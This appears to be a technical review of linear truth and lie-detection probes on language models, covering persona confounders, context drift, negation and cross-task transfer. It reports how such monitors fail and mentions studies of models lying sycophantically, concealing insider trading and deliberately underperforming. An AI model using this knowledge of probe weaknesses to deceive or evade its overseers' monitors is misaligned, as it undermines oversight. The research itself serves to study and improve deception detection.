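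Claude Opus 4.8 helped generate the questions, a second model filtered the answers, and one of the researchers reviewed what remained by hand. This left 1,486 questions. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question twice, once as the assistant and once as the persona, giving 8,916 responses. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, Llama replied as the assistant that the evidence confirms the landing was real, and as a conspiracy theorist that the government had obviously faked it.

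In this plain version, the system prompt alone predicts the label, because every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe that only detects the phrase "staunch conspiracy theorist" would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on that persona's questions.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers put both answers after the same persona prompt, inserting each as if the model had just written it. A probe that detects only the persona now scores 0.5. The table gives AUROCs for the same earlier probes as in the likelihood test, and for the paper's own probe:

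| Training data | Llama 3.3, own prompts | Llama 3.3, shared prompt | Gemma 3, own prompts | Gemma 3, shared prompt | Gemma 4, own prompts | Gemma 4, shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements with negations, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.215 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.931 | 0.547 |
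| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.915 | 0.607 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.872 | 0.751 | 0.940 | 0.838 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.962 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Chat answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.632 | 0.916 |
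| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| The paper's own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 |

Most earlier probes scored well when each answer kept its own prompt, but several fell below chance when it did not. The probe trained on chat answers that repeat or contradict the prompt still scored well on all three models. In its training data, true and false answers follow the same prompt, so it could not have learned to use the prompt as a cue.

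The "Did you lie?" probe had a perfect score on Gemma 4 with separate prompts and 0.171 with a shared one. Together, these scores imply that the probe ranked true answers from the assistant highest, false answers from a persona in the middle, and true answers after a persona prompt mostly at the bottom. A probe that read only the active speaker's sincerity would instead score the assistant's true answers and the persona's false ones about equally. This probe seems to respond both to the persona prompt and to answers that don't fit it.

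The shared persona prompt has side effects. Under it, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the system prompt, and the model did not write it in that context. To check whether inserted answers alone confuse the probes, the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The average AUROC on Llama was 0.798, compared with 0.676 under the shared persona prompt, so insertion does not explain the drop.

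### Testing for persona belief and compliance

Alongside the likelihood test described earlier, the researchers use two more tests for properties that a probe might read instead of truth. The first property is agreement with the active persona. In one example, they use a system prompt to tell the model that it is playing Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42, and that its reply may agree or disagree with her. They then insert each number as the answer and compare the probe's scores. A probe that follows Nora's belief would score 13 higher than 42, giving an AUROC of 0.

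The second property is compliance with instructions. The system prompt demands a single integer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the type of bracket alone is no help. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | Llama 3.3, belief | Llama 3.3, compliance | Gemma 3, belief | Gemma 3, compliance | Gemma 4, belief | Gemma 4, compliance |
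|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements with negations, plain text | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.906 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.514 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.044 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.601 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.026 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.883 | 0.285 |
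| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.974 | 0.113 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.799 | 0.625 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Chat answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 1.000 | 0.046 | 0.995 | 0.492 | 0.001 | 0.970 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.000 | 0.956 | 0.160 | 0.082 | 0.382 | 0.551 |
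| The paper's own probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paper's conclusion that every earlier probe fails at least one of the three confounder tests holds on Llama but not on Gemma 4. On Llama, each earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one test, usually compliance. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but still failed under the shared persona prompt, so some other confounder must affect it, as the researchers acknowledge.

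The low compliance score for the plain-text probe on Llama is surprising because the probe's training data contain no instructions that a statement could follow or break. The paper suggests that models learn honesty as a rule to follow, so false statements and broken rules may produce similar activations. If so, a probe could confuse the two even when trained on data without instructions.

The belief scores are erratic, with the chat-format probe scoring 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. Scores of 0 or 1 are easy to get from 100 similar pairs, because one consistent feature can decide every comparison. The results show that a probe can follow a persona's stated belief, but they are weak evidence about how strongly it does so in general.

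### A probe trained on answers that disobey

The paper's own probe is a logistic regression on the token that marks the end of the assistant's turn. Its training data cover city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. A third of the examples are affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and in the rest the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt might say "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as answers and label each by whether it is factually correct, so the answer that obeys the system prompt is always labeled false.

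This third format accounts for the compliance scores. On Llama, the otherwise similar chat-format probe scored 0.105 without it, and adding it raised the score to 1.000. The persona results on Llama depend more on the choice of token. Reading the plain-text probe at the end-of-turn token instead of the last word raised its AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the chat format changed it little, to 0.885, and adding the disobedient answers raised it to 0.975. The gap between the chat-format probe and the final one was far larger on Gemma 4, where they scored 0.215 and 0.988.

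The persona results are better evidence than the perfect confounder scores because the training data contain no personas. The researchers designed those data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood, and they say that success on the confounder tests is unsurprising. In the persona tests, however, the probe was not the best on every model. Under the shared prompt on Gemma 3, it scored 0.900, while the probe trained on repeated or contradicted prompts scored 0.934.

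Fictional personas were the hardest. Under the shared prompt, the score for the British wizard was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The paper suggests that the training text describes these worlds so fully and consistently that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. Some of the questions may also contribute to the difficulty, such as "Is a winged horse a living animal?", which has different answers in zoology and in the Harry Potter books. The study covers only personas set by a system prompt in single-turn conversations.

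### How a premise moves the verdict

Ordinary sentences in a prompt can change a probe's output, just as a persona can. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a claim and measured how the probe's score for the claim changed. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the probed claim is that "June" is the correct answer.

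The model could use such premises in two ways. It could take the context at its word, in which case calling a premise "incorrect" should remove its support for the claim. Or it could rely on its own view of the premise and ignore the label. For a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on claims without premises, the average scores were:

| Label on the premises | Claim that the premises support | Claim that they contradict |
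|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| "incorrect" | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Without premises, the average over all claims was 0.50. Changing the label moved the scores towards the middle, so the readout depends partly on what the context asserts. But the supported claims still scored higher, perhaps because the model kept its own view of the premises or knew the answer. In another model, OLMo 7B, the later layers depended more on what the context asserted in the version trained to follow instructions than in the other version. This suggests that chatbots may be especially inclined to treat what their context asserts as true.

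Text with no bearing on the claim also changed the scores. For the same probe, replacing the premises with random letters ("Wpbjd qixtdxox lmhpnxdoza") changed the score 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, on average. True but unrelated premises changed it 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained on claims with premises, the figures fell to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still large for irrelevant text.

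To test whether the model uses these readings, Schouten and colleagues shifted the premises' activations in Llama 2 13B along the truth direction, towards "false". Scores for supported claims fell by at most about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted claims rose. A premise's position along the direction therefore partly determines the scores of later claims. This means that part of the context effect is a kind of inference, in which the model treats a premise as true and draws a conclusion from it.

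Context can also rotate the direction that encodes truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vectors that encode a statement's truth with and without context in four models. The vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones. A fixed probe may therefore misread a statement in context because it reads along the wrong direction, even if the model's assessment has not changed.

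### Drift over a conversation

The largest shifts come from conversations in which the model has already taken a position. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction on Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with both answers inserted. Their measure is

margin = sum over questions of (probe logit for the true answer − probe logit for the false answer).

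If the true answer gets 2 and the false one −1, a question contributes 3. If the scores swap, it contributes −3.

When the prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and showed two questions with wrong answers, the margin reversed, and false answers to new science questions scored higher than true ones. The direction had evidently captured something like which answer fits the context. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by factual truth, to the training data, refitted the direction, and used this more robust version for the rest of the study.

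They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claims to be a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic turned negative. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The chakra questions are a cleaner test, because the labels for the consciousness questions count it as a fact that the model has no conscious experience, which is debatable.

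The model's answers changed as well. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The probe readout and the output therefore changed together. At the end of the chakra conversation, both favour the false answers, so a researcher who compared them there would find little or no knowledge missing from the output. Yet the same model answers most of these questions correctly in a fresh conversation.

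Lampinen and colleagues attribute the shifts to role-play rather than to a change in what the model believes. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. For example, a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the readings, although the model appeared to have written it. At the end of the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies partly reversed the shift in the margin. A lasting change of belief would probably not reverse so quickly.

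These results suggest that the probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, which has passed only single-turn tests, may be unreliable over a longer conversation. Its disobedient answers serve much the same purpose as Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples, which did not keep their direction stable over a conversation. However, Lampinen and colleagues tried few conversations, mostly on one model. The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion version.

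### Whether role-playing models believe their lines

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller shifts. They studied ten historical figures and five general types from past eras, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they compared false statements the persona would have accepted (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves) with false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them can't come from truth alone.

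The researchers induced the personas in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt and a list of biographical facts. A stronger method was training the model on 300 answers in character. The strongest was Open Character Training, in which the model learns a written description of the character's worldview and then describes itself as that character. For comparison, the researchers tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly.

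They rescaled each probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, and measured how far training raised the scores of false statements. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own words, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended the claim. A third measure was how often it reasoned from the claim in answering a related question. On Llama, the results were:

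| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row supports the view that role-play is shallow. These models gave their identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe score barely changed and they usually retracted the claim, often while still in the role. The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because its probe score covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while its other two figures cover a wider set of false claims, none of them a historical figure's beliefs.

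Role-play did affect the scores selectively. Under every method, statements the persona would have accepted kept higher scores than matched statements it would have rejected. Individual scores also helped predict which claims the fine-tuned personas would defend. The personas defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues call this relationship weak but unambiguous.

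The statements' scores before training complicate the claim that the model represents these beliefs as false. After the lighter training, the statements that the persona accepted averaged 0.43 on Llama, only 0.05 higher than before. They must therefore have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood. The probe may be responding to how plausible the statements sound or how often people once asserted them. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

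Sturgeon and colleagues may have got different results from Lampinen and colleagues partly because they mostly read statements the user had made, while Lampinen and colleagues read answers from the model's side of the conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they scored the statements in the model's turn. It may matter more that Lampinen and colleagues' model had already argued for the claim over several turns.

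### When a moving verdict is an error

If a probe is meant to measure stored knowledge, its readout should not change with the conversation. The weights did not change during the chakra conversation, and the model would still answer most of the questions correctly in a new one, but a probe that follows the conversation misses this knowledge. It would also be a poor monitor, because it would classify false statements as true exactly when the context had led the model to make them.

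A probe meant to measure the model's current working assumption should change its verdict with the premise. Schouten and colleagues also used claims about a picture that the model cannot see. After reading that four children are playing in some water, the model should treat "The children are wet" as true. It has no stored knowledge of that picture, so a probe that ignored the premise would be useless. An actor playing an astronomer who believes the Earth stands still likewise has to keep track of what follows from that belief. Schouten and colleagues' intervention suggests that models use such assumptions in later judgements.

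Some shifts in a probe's readout have no sensible cause, which is the strongest objection to treating every shift as a working assumption. Random letters give no reason to reconsider when New York's days are shortest, and the wrong kind of bracket does not make a sum less correct. A probe that responds to them is wrong whether it is taken to read the model's own belief or a working assumption.

The same activations seem to contain both the assistant's view and the persona's. Under a shared flat-earther prompt on Llama, the disobedience-trained probe almost always ranked the assistant's answers above the flat-earther's. Across the 15 personas, the "Did you lie?" probe mostly ranked the persona's answers higher. The view a probe reflects depends on its training data and the choice of token, so its score alone can't establish that either view is the model's real belief.

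The choice of reading also determines what a gap between what a model states and what it knows means. When a model plays a flat-earther, its answers differ greatly from the readout of a probe for default belief, but this only shows that the model is playing a role. The model isn't hiding the knowledge, since it will state it once the persona prompt is removed. Other cases are harder, such as when a model agrees with a mistaken user to please them, because the ordinary assistant itself is giving the false answer.

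## How far a probe works beyond its training statements

A truth probe can fail when a persona or a long conversation changes much of the text that a model reads, or when the only change is the added word "not".

### Statements with "not" in them

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear probe on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 60 layers. They trained it on six sets of mostly affirmative statements and tested it on a seventh, which was either scientific facts or companies. They then tested the same probe on negations of statements from that seventh set, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they trained new probes on all seven sets plus negations from one of the two test topics, and tested them on negations from the other. Accuracy in per cent was:

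| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, wider training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, wider training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six original probes did worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones. The results after wider training are weaker evidence for this, at least for the facts, because only 550 of the more than 16,000 training statements were negations, and a probe can fit such data well while getting most of the negations wrong.

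Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS, which trains without labels, on contrast pairs made of a statement and its negation. It did no better, with accuracy of only 50% to 57% despite a loss close to zero. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect the negation itself, giving affirmative statements an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. Normalising the activations was meant to prevent this, but these probes had a hidden layer, and a non-linear probe can use differences between the two groups that remain after normalisation.

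### One direction that flips and one that does not

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each activation as

h ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P.

The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whether or not the statement contains "not". The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, reverses when "not" is added: true statements lie further along it than false ones if they are affirmative, but less far if they are negated. It behaves like the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, because a statement's position along it depends on whether the statement would be true without any "not". "Paris is not in Japan" is true but would be false without the "not", so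 its activation differs from the topic average by t_G − t_P.

In affirmative statements the two directions always change together, so a probe trained only on those has no way to separate them and learns something like t_G + t_P. If the two are at right angles and have lengths G and P, this probe gives the following scores, measured from the topic average:

- true affirmative statement: (t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = G² + P²
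- true negated statement: (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = G² − P²

False statements get the same scores as their true counterparts, but with the opposite sign. If G is 1 and P is 2, a true affirmative statement scores 5 and a true negated one scores −3, so the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If G and P are equal, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. It works on them only if G is larger than P.

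Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares from labelled statements on six topics, with and without "not". They used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. When they left one topic out of the fitting and tested on it, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P's AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, neither of which was in the training data. A classifier that uses both directions was 94% accurate on factual statements, and equally accurate at detecting falsehoods that the model generated in more realistic scenarios.

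They call the structure universal because they found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. On their account, a probe trained on a narrow set of statements can fail on negated statements even when the activations contain the information it needs.

### The same probe at different depths

The layer determines which of the two directions is stronger. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. They worked well on negated statements only from the middle layers onwards.

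This is roughly what the formula predicts. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. If we use these shares as the squared lengths, G² − P² is negative, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should give reversed answers on negated ones. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, so the probe should perform close to chance on negated statements. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and t_P faded. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models encode truth.

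They also say that the early probes mainly capture a sentence's polarity, meaning whether it contains "not". That can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only "not" would score all affirmative statements alike. The early layers seem to encode whether the terms in a statement, such as Paris and France, belong together before the model combines this with the negation.

Probes on early layers do well on held-out affirmative statements but label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Someone who chose a layer using only affirmative statements would miss this error.

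### Counting, sums and instructions

A probe can fail on statements that are harder to check, even if they don't contain the word "not". Poulis and colleagues wrote tasks that take more and more steps to check, from a single city's location to counts ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) and sums with one, two or three operations. The wrong totals were off by at most 10, so the errors were not obvious.

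Probes for simple facts, negations and pairs of facts reached almost perfect performance in the early to middle layers. Probes for sums and longer lists improved only in later layers. A model can check a claim about a list of two cities without really counting, and probes for these claims behaved like those for simple facts, with the difficulty starting at three cities.

At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but the probe trained on shorter ones used the wrong direction to read it. A probe trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones, where true and false statements overlapped heavily in the activations. This result is harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not test whether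 the model could do these sums. If the model had not computed a total by the end of the statement, no probe could find one in the activations. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

Some transfers between subjects succeeded. A probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, although the two kinds of statement share almost no words.

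Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this instruction were almost at right angles, and a probe trained without the instruction lost much of its accuracy in some layers when tested on activations from prompts that included it. However, different wordings of the instruction gave very similar directions. Adding the instruction also improved transfer from sums to simple facts, raising the average AUROC for probes trained on one-operation sums from 0.96 to 1.0.

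One possible reason is that the model is about to output a verdict. The text after a plain statement doesn't have to indicate whether the statement is true, but the next word after "Answer:" is likely to be "Yes" or "No", whether the statement is about sums or cities. A probe at that position could do well on both topics by detecting the answer the model is about to give. Replacing the colon with a full stop gave similar results in the layers where truth directions emerge, but the model was still prompted for an answer. If this explanation is right, the instruction makes probes transfer better by tying them more closely to the model's output, which makes them less useful for finding knowledge that doesn't appear in the output.

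### One truth direction or many

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models have a separate truth direction for each type of task. They studied three models with four to eight billion parameters, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B, on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Their probes did not score statements written by the researchers, but predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, as judged by another language model.

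Probes transferred well between similar tasks, such as the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but not between most other pairs. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That description is too strong for values near 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

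They also trained sparse probes, which give most of the 3,584 numbers a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. The low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because when several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. A small difference in the data can change which one it keeps.

Their test on unseen tasks is more convincing. Probes trained on six of the tasks and tested on the seventh had substantially lower AUROCs than probes trained on the seventh itself. The gap did not close when the researchers used the seventh task's labels only to reweight and add the six other probes. A more complex probe with 16 small networks did no better than a linear one trained on the same six tasks.

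Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With an ordinary threshold, it accepted 34% on average and 69% at the 80th percentile. The most cautious method they tried cut the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

When they trained a single probe on all seven tasks, it performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. They treat this gap as further evidence of separate directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that poor transfer from one task to another shows only that training on the first task did not find a general direction. Such a direction may still exist, just as t_G existed even though probes trained on affirmative statements failed.

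A probe trained on several subjects together can classify statements about all of them even if the model has no single notion of truth. Suppose a true sum shifts the activation by (1, 0) and a false one by (−1, 0), while true and false statements about cities shift it by (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on sums could have weights (1, 0), which give every city statement a score of 0. Training on both subjects could produce weights (1, 1), which give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1, although the model in this example encodes truth completely separately for sums and cities. Success on a task absent from the training would be better evidence of a shared notion of truth, but Azizian and colleagues' probes mostly failed on such tasks.

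### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of statements, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They distinguish five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
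| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. This transfer extended partly to existing tests in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role.

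For one of two further datasets, on sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question from a user whose biography claimed expertise and who favoured a particular answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the honest control, the biography and question were the same but the user favoured a different answer, and the model kept its original reply.

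For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted false statements as honest and true ones as lies, because the user then expects falsehoods.

Probes trained on the five truth types had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both datasets. But a single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

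The labels make both failures harder to interpret. In the inverted dataset, every statement labeled a lie is literally true, so a perfect detector of literal truth should have an AUROC of 0, while a perfect detector of whether a statement fits what the user expects should have an AUROC of 1. A score of 0.55 matches neither. In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truth types, which is consistent with it having partly learned to rank false statements above true ones. The jointly trained probe can't be detecting literal truth alone, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary text and below them after the dishonesty prompt.

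The sycophancy label records whether the model changed its answer, not whether the new answer is false. Sometimes the user may be right and the model's first reply wrong. The model may also treat the user's claim to have a doctorate in mathematics as evidence and come to favour the user's answer. It would then not be lying in the usual sense, and a probe for its current assessment would have no lie to detect. The experiment shows that probes for factual truth do not reliably detect this kind of agreement, but not that the model still favoured its first answer.

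### Comparing two probes

Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to compare probes. It gives every direction equal weight, even though activations hardly vary along most of them. In their data, the variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

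Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted similarity is (4 − 0.01)/(4 + 0.01), or 0.995, because both scores depend almost entirely on the first number. Probes can therefore agree about actual statements even when their truth directions are at right angles.

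Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A close fit is to be expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the same domain as the test data and classifies it almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. The measure helps diagnose why transfer fails, but it can't predict transfer to a new subject until someone has collected labels there and trained a probe on them.

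Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what remained. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked broadly. After removing these shared directions, they still found some that were accurate in one domain but close to chance in others. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist, which would explain why researchers have found evidence for both.

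### Which directions affect the output

If the model itself used the general direction to measure truth, shifting activations along it should make correct answers more probable relative to wrong ones. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much the shift changed the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

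Shifting along the domain-specific directions raised the natural log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was originally four times as probable as the wrong one, the ratio would become about 4.2 in the first case and 3.7 in the second. These effects are small, and they were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses the specific ones. But the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from factual data, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did.

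Detecting a property and changing a model's behaviour can also require different training methods. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probes for three properties on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and situations with serious consequences, logistic regression was better for detection, and the difference of means was better for changing behaviour. The reverse was true for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. In some cases, the best layer for changing behaviour came well before the best layer for detection.

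The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant also affects transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their truth types, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in the activations may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show which causes which, but it does show that a probe that is reliable on a base model may not be reliable on the assistant built from it.

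### When a new probe fails as well

None of these transfer tests can show whether a probe fails because the activations lack the information or because the probe reads the wrong direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe for each kind of altered text and tested it on other statements altered in the same way. If the alteration had only changed which direction encodes truth, the new probe could learn that direction.

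Researchers added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the altered statements were by perplexity, which is high when a model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For OLMo, whose training data is public, perplexity closely tracked how rare the text's word sequences were in that data.

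On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96, but these fell as the text became more unusual. The pattern held for most of the ten models and on four datasets. The probes also separated true from false less well, at a similar rate of decline, on the exam questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form.

Negation was an exception, because new probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as the original probes did on the original statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the trained probes rather than the model's representations. The two-direction formula also predicts that the new probes would succeed. Among negated statements alone, true ones shift by t_G − t_P and false ones shift by the reverse, so a new probe can learn t_G − t_P.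 The new probes' success therefore does not show that negated and affirmative statements share a direction.

### Reading the slope

Haller and colleagues summarise each decline in one number. Every version of a dataset is a point with an average perplexity and an AUROC, and they fit a straight line through the points. A flat line means that unusual text makes no difference to the AUROC, while a steep downward one means that the AUROC falls quickly. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B were:

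| Score | Slope |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.43 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.46 |
| P(True) | −0.64 |

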